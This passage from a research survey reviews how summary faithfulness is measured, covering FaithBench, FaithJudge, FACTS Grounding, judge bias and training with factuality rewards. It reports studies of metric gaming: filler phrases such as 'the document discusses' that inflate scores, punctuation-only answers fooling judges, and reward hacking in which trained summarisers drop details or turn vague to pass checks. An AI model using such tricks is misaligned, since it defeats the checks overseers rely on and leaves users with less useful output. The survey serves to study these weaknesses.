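FaithBench provides human labels for some of the summaries on the original leaderboard. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors (HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher, an NLI model from *TRUE*, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges) on summaries by ten language models. They chose passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed any that were garbled or needed special knowledge of sport. The published version has 75 passages and 750 summaries.

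Two or three of the 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled each summary. They worked alone at first and then discussed their differences. Agreement beyond chance was as low as 0 in the first round, but after discussion it reached 0.75 for distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. These are some of the short examples from the instructions:

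| Label | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | It was almost 3 hours late. |
| Benign | President Biden visited Japan. | Joe Biden was in Japan. |
| Unwanted, intrinsic | I ate the pizza. | I tossed away the pizza. |
| Unwanted, extrinsic | I ordered a pizza. | The pizza is yummy. |

The boundary between benign and unwanted hallucinations was hard to apply. One source gives the number of confirmed "cases" in China and elsewhere on 22 February 2020, and the summary calls them cases of "the disease". Annotators labelled this unwanted, although any reader who remembers the pandemic would know it is true. Another summary calls *Finding Dory* a film when the source mentions only its directors and screenwriters, and annotators labelled this benign. By FaithBench's definition, both additions should be benign.

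The labels suggest that very low rates on the original leaderboard were partly due to missed errors. Annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries (40%), the lowest rate of the ten models. These passages came from a set of about 1,000, so even if all its other summaries were faithful, GPT-4o's true rate on the whole set would still be about 3%. HHEM later measured a rate of 0.6% for a different model, which may have been better, but such a low rate needs human confirmation.

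To test detectors, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated, and benign and consistent ones as acceptable:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claim by claim (RAGAS) | 62.3% |
| o1-mini, whole summary | 61.2% |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% |
| MiniCheck, best version | 55.2% |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9% |
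| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% |

Detectors may be more accurate on ordinary summaries than these results suggest. When detectors disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong, so choosing such cases pushes their scores towards 50%. The effect is strongest for the five detectors that Bao and colleagues used to choose the passages, including HHEM-2.1-Open. The types of mistake are more informative than the scores. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had passed as consistent.

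### Judging a whole summary or one claim at a time

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is direct prompting. The judge receives the source, the summary and an instruction to decide whether the source supports everything in the summary. It writes a response, often with some reasoning first, and a program extracts the verdict. The judge can use the whole context, but it may miss one wrong detail in a long text.

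Claim-by-claim judging splits the summary into short statements and fails the whole summary if any statement is unsupported. This directs attention to every detail, but each statement adds a chance of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of supported statements, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful summary with ten statements has a 26% chance of failing (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Splitting can also remove context needed to judge a statement.

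Tamber and colleagues compared the two methods on four sets of summaries: FaithBench, the newest group in AggreFact, the summaries in RAGTruth, and meeting summaries from TofuEval. They left out the benign and questionable cases in FaithBench. The table gives balanced accuracy, and the results for the two OpenAI models come from the FACTS Grounding prompt for whole summaries.

| Checker | Four sets, whole summary | Four sets, by claim | FaithBench, whole summary | FaithBench, by claim |
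|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 67.1% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 62.5% | 68.8% | 55.0% | 61.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.5% | 71.2% | 55.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 73.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini | 75.0% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 67.4% |

Splitting summaries helped the two smallest checkers but lowered the average accuracy of the others. A small classifier may have trouble with a summary that contains many facts, whereas a large model can already check each fact separately, so splitting mainly adds false alarms. HHEM gained 14 points on FaithBench from splitting, but Vectara's leaderboard runs it on whole summaries.

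The two studies got different results with GPT-4o on FaithBench. Bao and colleagues found that claim-by-claim judging was 6 to 10 points better than direct prompting, while Tamber and colleagues found almost no difference. Of two direct prompts, the FACTS Grounding one did worse than the simpler one in the first study and better in the second. Tamber and colleagues had adjusted the prompts slightly and left out the borderline summaries, and either change could explain the differences. A gap of a few points between judging methods on FaithBench is therefore weak evidence for choosing one of them.

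### FaithJudge and labelled examples for the same source

Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with their human annotations, before it assesses a new one. The annotations include the marked passages, the relevant parts of the source and the labels. FaithBench has ten summaries per article, so the researchers could test the method on each summary, using the other nine as examples.

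With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. GPT-4o reached 79.5%. A majority vote among several models did not improve on o3-mini alone.

The examples probably help because models tend to make similar mistakes with the same text. If one annotated summary puts the Disclosure song on James Taylor's album, the judge can check the next summary for the same error. The annotations also show how strict the annotators were. Consistent with this, the judge caught more hallucinations when given more examples, but passed slightly fewer faithful summaries.

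The counts for o3-mini show where it still had trouble:

| Human label | Judged consistent | Judged hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |

The 84.0% is the average of 87% accuracy on consistent summaries and 81% on unwanted ones. It leaves out the middle rows, where the judge's verdicts were divided. When Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable summaries as hallucinated, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the FACTS Grounding prompt. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth's summaries, where FaithJudge reached 84.9% and the FACTS prompt 80.3%.

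FaithJudge can score any number of new models on the annotated articles, which makes it useful for a leaderboard, but it cannot check a summary of a document that nobody has annotated. The test also favours FaithJudge somewhat, because the same group of annotators labelled both its examples and the summaries being tested. It could score higher by reproducing the annotators' habits, including their errors, and Tamber and colleagues did find some wrong labels. Newer models may also make mistakes that none of the older summaries contain.

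FaithJudge ranked ten models more like human annotators did than Vectara's HHEM leaderboard did. When any of the three hallucination labels counted against a summary, FaithJudge put six of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order to the human labels, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard. Part of HHEM's disadvantage comes from its use in choosing the passages.

Tamber and colleagues also published a ranking based on FaithJudge. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 7.6% of its responses hallucinated or invalid. Its rate was 25% on FaithBench's articles and 9% on RAGTruth's summaries, so a single model's rate can differ almost threefold between sets of articles, even with the same judge and method.

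### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of tasks. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, about half of them private. Each combines a document, a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. Some requests are for summaries, such as one of a French study of pregnancy after 40, and others are for answers or rewritten text. The researchers removed requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000.

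A response counts as grounded if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so a single unsupported claim fails it. This rule rewards vague responses, which have fewer claims that could be wrong. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The annual report supports the response, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," but the response gives no reasons.

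The judges therefore also decide whether each response adequately addresses the request. A response that does not is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it. Suppose one judge accepts 80 of 100 responses as grounded and another accepts 70, for an average of 75%. If five of the responses that both accepted are ineligible, the final score is 70%.

The original FACTS Grounding leaderboard used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Both versions average the judges' results because language models tend to favour their own output.

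Averaging also matters because judges differ in strictness. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses, and their own, with FaithJudge's examples. The table gives the number of responses that each judge considered hallucinated, out of 511:

| Responses by | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 52 | 71 |
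| o3-mini | 29 | 64 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 105 | 110 |

None of the judges ranked itself first unless the others did too. But Gemini's own hallucination rate was 6% according to one judge and 14% according to another. Averaging prevents any one judge from determining the score alone, but the result still depends on which judges are used. Scores from the two versions of FACTS Grounding are therefore not comparable.

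### How well the judges agree with people

The wording of a judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on about 400 responses that people had labelled. These are three of the results for GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 93.5% | 1.2% |
| Structured output (JSON) | 32.3% | 17.2% |
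| Structured output with a double check | 17.7% | 39.2% |

GPT-4o accepted nearly every response with the first prompt. With the third, it caught most ungrounded responses but rejected two fifths of the grounded ones. For each judge, Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for recognising grounded and ungrounded responses. The chosen pairs of judge and prompt scored between 69.7 and 71.5 out of 100.

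Cheng and colleagues tested judges on another 320 labelled responses. On these, the old judges scored at most 59.7 with the original prompts, and the two new ones scored about 65 with a revised prompt. The old judges had scored higher on the first sample, which shows how much measured agreement depends on the sample. Choosing the best of seven prompts on that first sample may also have inflated their earlier scores.

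A macro-F1 of 65 is hard to interpret, but the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report imply these rates:

| Judge | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses caught | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 49% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 68% | 71.6% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 78.8% |

Both judges have lower raw accuracy than a rule that accepts every response, although they catch many errors and the rule catches none. Gemini misses about half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 rejects more than a quarter of the grounded ones. Only 68 responses in the sample were ungrounded, so the share of them that each judge catches is uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

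If these error rates applied to every model, a model that was always grounded would score 78%, the average of the judges' acceptance rates. One that was never grounded would score about 42%, before any deductions for evasive answers. Scores would then span about 36 points instead of 100. Some published scores are below 42%, so either the error rates vary between models or many responses must be ineligible. Readers therefore cannot convert a FACTS score directly into the share of responses that people would call grounded.

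### Scores from late 2025

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published these scores for FACTS Grounding, averaged over the public and private prompts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
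| o4-mini | 29.3% |

The margins of error are about two or three points, so the order of the second, third and fourth models is uncertain. These margins reflect the limited number of prompts and do not measure systematic bias in the judges. The top four models all come from Google or OpenAI, which also developed the two judges. This could be a sign of favouritism, but GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini also come from OpenAI and are near the bottom of the table.

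Some newer models were less faithful than their predecessors. On Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro still leads the overall FACTS leaderboard, because the overall score also includes answering from memory, searching the web and interpreting images. The Grounding score is therefore more relevant than the overall score for choosing a summariser.

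Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31.0% of FACTS prompts but hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries of Vectara's articles. The difference could come from the judges, the tasks or the rule against evasive answers. When one error fails the whole text, texts with more claims also fail more often, even if the model is equally reliable in both tasks. If each claim independently had a 3% chance of being unsupported, 14% of summaries with five claims would fail, compared with 31% of responses with 12 claims.

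Both sets of scores are about a year old, and developers have since released stronger models. The scores are better evidence of how these leaderboards work than of how often the newest models hallucinate.

### Omissions and the audit of hospital summaries

HHEM and the FACTS grounding judges look for support for what the summary contains. An omitted fact gives them nothing to check. Suppose a hospital record contains four important facts: the patient had pneumonia, received an antibiotic, is allergic to penicillin and needs another X-ray in six weeks. The summary mentions only the pneumonia and the antibiotic. Two measures give different results:

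faithfulness = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary = 2 ÷ 2 = 100%

coverage = important facts in the summary ÷ important facts in the source = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

Removing a claim can improve a summary's score. If one unsupported claim is enough to fail a summary, a shorter one has fewer claims that could cause it to fail. Tamber and colleagues treat a summary's overall usefulness as a separate question.

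The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding catches the most extreme omissions, such as the response that gave no reasons for the fall in revenue. A summary that broadly answers the request but leaves out the allergy could still pass. To detect this, a judge would need to know which facts matter, and that depends on the reader. A doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic needs to know about the allergy, while a hospital's billing department may not. QuestEval estimates importance from human-written summaries, but what matters in a news article is a poor guide to what matters in a medical record.

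Human reviewers can look for both hallucinations and omissions. In an audit published in 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's hospital summaries and omissions in 47%. These figures are much higher than the rates on Vectara's leaderboard, but GPT-4 is an older model, and the documents and checking method also differed. The audit therefore cannot show how many hallucinations HHEM would have missed.

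It does show that omissions can be at least as common as hallucinations. Between 5% and 47% of the summaries had an omission but no hallucination, depending on how often the two faults occurred in the same summary, and a perfect factuality metric would have passed all of them.

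## What happens when a summary is changed to raise its factuality score

A summariser can raise its factuality score by adding text or by leaving facts out. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, edited summaries to see which changes affected their scores on six metrics. The metrics were QuestEval, the learned version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a T5 model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text's quality) and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score consistency directly.

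### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace first examined how well surface features predict human labels. They trained a small neural network on six of them: ROUGE-2 between summary and source, the share of the summary's names that occur in the source, the similarity of sentence embeddings, the shares of new words and new sentences, and the ratio of the two texts' lengths. They then sorted other summaries by the network's predictions:

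- **Easy:** the network was right and confident.
- **Medium:** the network was unsure.
- **Hard:** the network was confident but wrong.

A summary that takes nearly every word from its source but swaps two people's roles would probably be hard to judge, because the overlap suggests it is faithful. All six metrics performed best on easy summaries and poorly on hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC declined the most, while UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less.

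Some of this drop results from how the hard cases are defined. Surface features point to the wrong label in these cases, so any metric that partly relies on word overlap will do worse on them. Mislabelled summaries are also more likely to be in this group, so even a perfect metric would appear to do worse there. The differences between the metrics are therefore more informative than the drop itself.

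### Corrections, rewording and filler

A more direct test used GenAudit, a dataset in which people corrected unsupported summaries with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher. A GPT-4 model also edited the summaries in eight ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as paraphrasing them, reordering their sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

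GPT-4o-mini consistently gave the corrected summaries higher scores, and its scores changed little after the harmless edits. QuestEval and SummaC scores hardly changed when errors were corrected. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to an unsupported summary often raised its SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores at least as much as correcting the error did.

MiniCheck and UniEval also tended to give lower scores when a rewrite used "not" but was meant to keep the meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, so some of these lower scores may be deserved. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o make seven similar kinds of edit to summaries of long documents. An NLI model found few contradictions after most kinds of edit but more after negation. Only a human check could show how many of these were real errors.

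Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for wording that raises scores regardless of the source. They collected word pairs typical of each metric's highest-scoring summaries, including "the document" and "document discusses". They used these to make two phrases that contain no facts from the source: the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary entails the information in the document.

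On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to the real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as actually correcting the summaries did. The gain was often larger than that from replacing a small summariser, such as a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with a large one such as GPT-4.

In one example, AlignScore gave 0.33 to the statement that the PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on 29 November 2013. With the assertion of entailment appended, the score was 0.76, enough to pass at a threshold of 0.5. Ramprasad and Wallace chose such examples because they were striking, but the examples help to explain the effect. The last column below is the plain average of the two separate scores:

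| Metric | Summary | Phrase | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, learned | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score matches the average of the sentence scores. Filler would not raise the score if a metric used the lowest sentence score instead, and Schuster and colleagues found that this change did not reduce SummaC's accuracy. Averaging does not fully explain the SummaC and AlignScore examples, where the combined score is higher than the average. It also does not explain why a fragment with nothing to check scores 0.98.

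### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

GPT-4o-mini was almost unaffected by the filler, but empty text can affect LLM judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when grading answers to questions, accepted answers containing only punctuation in up to 35% of cases.

GPT-4o-mini's main weakness appeared when the source contradicted what the model had learned. Ramprasad and Wallace paired claims from Wikipedia with false variants and, for each variant, a document altered to support it. Suppose the real article says a company began in Berlin and the altered one says Vienna. If the altered article is the source, "Vienna" is faithful and "Berlin" is not, even though "Berlin" is true.

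GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with real sources and in 3.1% with altered sources, where the unsupported claim was true. The average difference between its scores for the two claims was also smaller with altered sources. A judge with this bias would rarely reverse the order of two summaries, but it might accept additions such as "2016" in the summary about the London election because they match facts in its training data.

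Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges, including newer ones, on a related task. The judges graded answers to questions against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a wrong one. The instructions required a judge to follow the reference even then. These are some of the accuracies on science questions, where the replacement was an unrelated answer of the same type:

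| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | −48.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | −49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | −13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | −2.3 |

Most of the judges' errors were rejections of answers that matched the replaced reference. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement agreed with a judge's belief, so the judges' knowledge probably caused the loss.

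Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation because larger models were not reliably better, but their own figures are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and reasoning removed most of Qwen3-30B's loss. *Task Matters* suggests that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 may be more biased judges, but its evidence is how GPT-5.2 answered questions, not how it graded answers. All of this evidence concerns short answers, and a summary gives a judge many more claims to compare with the source.

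### Whether unusual inputs are a fair test

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge the objection that metrics' scores mean little for summaries ending in "the document discusses", because the metrics were not trained on such texts. They answer that researchers present these metrics as suitable for any source and any summary.

The objection is reasonable if the metric only has to score ordinary summaries, which seldom end in a fragment. Even then it does not cover everything, because the wording came from summaries that had scored well, and a summariser might easily add a true but irrelevant sentence. The objection is much weaker when developers optimise a summariser for the score, because training then favours any text that scores well, including text the metric's developers never anticipated.

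### Choosing the summary with the highest score

The mildest form of optimisation uses the metric to choose among the summarisers' outputs, leaving the summarisers themselves unchanged. Maynez and colleagues tried this with the four systems in the XSum study, selecting the summary with the highest entailment probability for each article. They also trained the entailment model further on their own annotations, always testing it on articles it had not seen.

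| Summary used | ROUGE-1 | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always BertS2S, the best single system | 38.4 | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Highest entailment probability | 35.9 | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| The same, after training on the annotations | 37.3 | 31.7% | 38.8% |

Annotators had already judged every candidate, so the gain in faithfulness is measured by human judgments rather than by the metric used to select summaries. About 23 more summaries out of 500 were faithful.

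Maynez and colleagues point out that ROUGE fell because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BertS2S. Choosing randomly among the four systems' summaries would have given an average ROUGE-1 of 32.9, with 23.4% of the summaries faithful. Selection by entailment improved on both figures, so the experiment does not show that more faithful summaries must resemble the references less.

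Selection cannot produce a summary better than the best candidate, and more than two thirds of the selected summaries were still unfaithful. To improve on this, researchers have to change the summariser itself.

### Entailment as a training reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, started from a T5 model trained on XSum's references. The model then wrote summaries of its own, and an 11-billion-parameter NLI model, the one from *TRUE*, scored them against the source. The reward for each token y has two parts:

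r = (1 − α) · r_NLI + α · r_KL

r_NLI = log P(source entails summary) at the end of the summary, and 0 before that

r_KL = log [P(y) in the original model ÷ P(y) in the new model]

The second part discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose α is 0.1 and the new model raises the probability of one word from 0.2 to 0.8. The penalty is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14. If the change raises the probability of entailment from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is 0.9 × log 1.8 = 0.53, which outweighs the penalty.

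Roit and colleagues compared two values of α with ordinary training and with training only on the 60% of references that the NLI model accepted. For 100 articles, three people rated each summary and had to answer "no" for even a slight fault. The other columns cover the whole test set. Q², the question-based metric tested in *TRUE*, was not used in the training.

| Model | Passed by the NLI model | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Average length | "Supported", by people |
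|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% |
| Filtered references | 74.5% | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3% |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% |

These results are good evidence that a factuality reward can work. With α = 0.1, the share of summaries that passed the NLI model's check rose by 31 points, and the share of human ratings that were "supported" rose by 29. Raters also found these summaries more concise and better at covering the main point (78.0%, compared with 61.6% after ordinary training). XSum's references scored lowest, at 23.6% supported, which agrees closely with the earlier XSum study.

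The score was still a poor guide to how many summaries were faithful. After training, the NLI model passed nearly all of them, so its score could do little more to improve the summariser. Yet for 39 of the 100 articles, the majority of raters found unsupported content in the summary, usually a small addition such as a name, number or role. One article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The NLI model had passed most of these 39 summaries, perhaps because it used knowledge from outside the article, a weakness that Ramprasad and Wallace later found in GPT-4o-mini.

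To see what the summariser had learned, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose NLI verdict changed during training with α = 0.2, nearly all from unsupported to supported. The model often made a summary safer by making it less specific. In 27 cases it dropped a detail, for example that police suspected two arrested people of manslaughter. In 13 it replaced a detail with something broader, for example changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

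The 220-million-parameter version of T5 learned to write summaries about half as long as the references, while the two larger versions changed the length of their summaries only slightly. Researchers call this kind of shortening reward hacking, because the model raises the score in a way its designers did not intend.

### How much of the gain comes from copying

Copying from the source can also raise the score. Durmus and colleagues had observed that errors became more common as summary sentences departed further from its wording. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues therefore asked whether methods said to improve faithfulness do more than make a model copy.

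They measured copying by coverage, the share of a summary's words that occur in the source. They divided the training data into four groups by the coverage of the references and trained a separate BART model on each, with no other attempt to improve faithfulness. Crowdworkers then judged the models' summaries of 200 texts. On Gigaword headlines, faithfulness rose with coverage:

| Training references | Coverage | Faithful |
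|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four models give a control curve of faithfulness against coverage. A method improves on copying alone only if its summaries are more faithful than the curve predicts for their coverage. The predictions in the next table are estimated from straight lines between the four points. The two methods in the middle rows are Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation and Goyal and Durrett's training method, which skips unsupported words.

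| Model | Coverage | Faithful | Predicted by the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Skipping unsupported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Neither method beat the curve on Gigaword, although skipping words beat it on WikiHow, a collection of how-to instructions. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying, but on the curve, the extra copying in loss truncation accounts for only about 0.6 points of its 3.8-point gain over ordinary BART. Their figures support the narrower conclusion that training on references that copy more would have worked at least as well. With only 200 texts, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

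The selector in the last row is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one candidate summary from each of the four control models, rejects unfaithful ones using a version of FactCC trained further on human labels, and picks the remaining candidate with the most new wording. The chosen summaries were about as faithful as ordinary BART's, with much less copying. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to choose instead, 98% of the summaries were faithful and coverage was still only 63.6%. The four candidates therefore nearly always included a faithful summary in new wording, and the difficulty was recognising it.

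Copying probably explains little of the improvement that Roit and colleagues found. With α = 0.1, coverage rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, and the copied passages still averaged about one word. On the steepest part of the Gigaword curve, a six-point rise in coverage came with a rise of four or five points in faithfulness, far less than the 29-point rise in the human ratings. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ. Greater faithfulness may also have caused some of the rise in coverage, since removing an invented name removes a word that is not in the source.

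### Factuality rewards for language models

By 2025, researchers were applying similar training to language models. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 10,000 passages with questions whose answers a program could check, which let them avoid using a factuality metric as the reward. Half the passages contradicted real facts, so a model could not rely on its memory.

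The model being trained writes a full answer and a short one, and earns a point if the short answer is right. The program then replaces the passage with the full answer and asks the model the question again. A correct reply earns another point, and using the right format earns a third. Repeating the question tests whether the full answer contains the necessary information, but the model can still earn all three points if that answer also includes something false.

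Training still improved the models' summaries, although the training data contained none. On 1,000 XSum articles, the share of summaries in which MiniCheck found support for every statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and from 63.4% to 72.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. GPT-4o scored 80.7%. MiniCheck was not the reward, so training did not directly encourage the models to exploit its faults.

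When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the Llama model learned to copy pieces of the passage instead of writing full responses. GPT-4o's rating of its longer texts fell to 23.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 after the full training. They did not report a MiniCheck score for this version because copying had made the score meaningless.

Three doctoral students compared the trained Llama model with the original on 90 texts, 30 of them summaries, and found fewer hallucinations in the trained model's output, with no loss of quality. Thirty summaries are too few to confirm a ten-point gain with much precision.

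Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used metrics for training but required two of them to agree. They had a model write two similar summaries of each source, then scored both with SBERTScore, which compares sentence embeddings of the summary and the source, and with the learned version of SummaC. They dropped the pair if the two metrics gave different summaries the higher score, which happened for 27% to 37% of pairs. Training on the remaining pairs raised the probability of the preferred summary relative to the other.

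The table gives results for XSum, with AlignScore scaled from 0 to 100. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the newly trained model's summary for overall quality.

| Model | AlignScore, before | AlignScore, after | ROUGE-L, before | ROUGE-L, after | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 59.7 | 75.8 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 44.2% |
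| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 | 88.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 7 billion | 82.5 | 83.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 39.0% |

The agreement rule helped BART considerably. Without it, the same training raised BART's AlignScore only to 78.5. But for the two newer models, the gains were small, and GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the original summaries. Its explanations suggest that the trained models left out details that the originals included, to avoid mistakes.

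No human evaluators checked whether the new summaries were more faithful. The AlignScore results are weak evidence because AlignScore works in much the same way as SummaC, and the filler phrases that Ramprasad and Wallace tested affect both metrics' scores. Ye and colleagues also had ChatGPT classify the errors, and it labelled more summaries correct after training, but this is another automatic judgement.

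The same loss of detail occurs when developers train models to write long factual answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that rewarding the share of correct claims tends to make responses shorter and less detailed. Newer rewards are designed to prevent this. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one that adds terms for detail and relevance, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for covering relevant facts as well as for being truthful.
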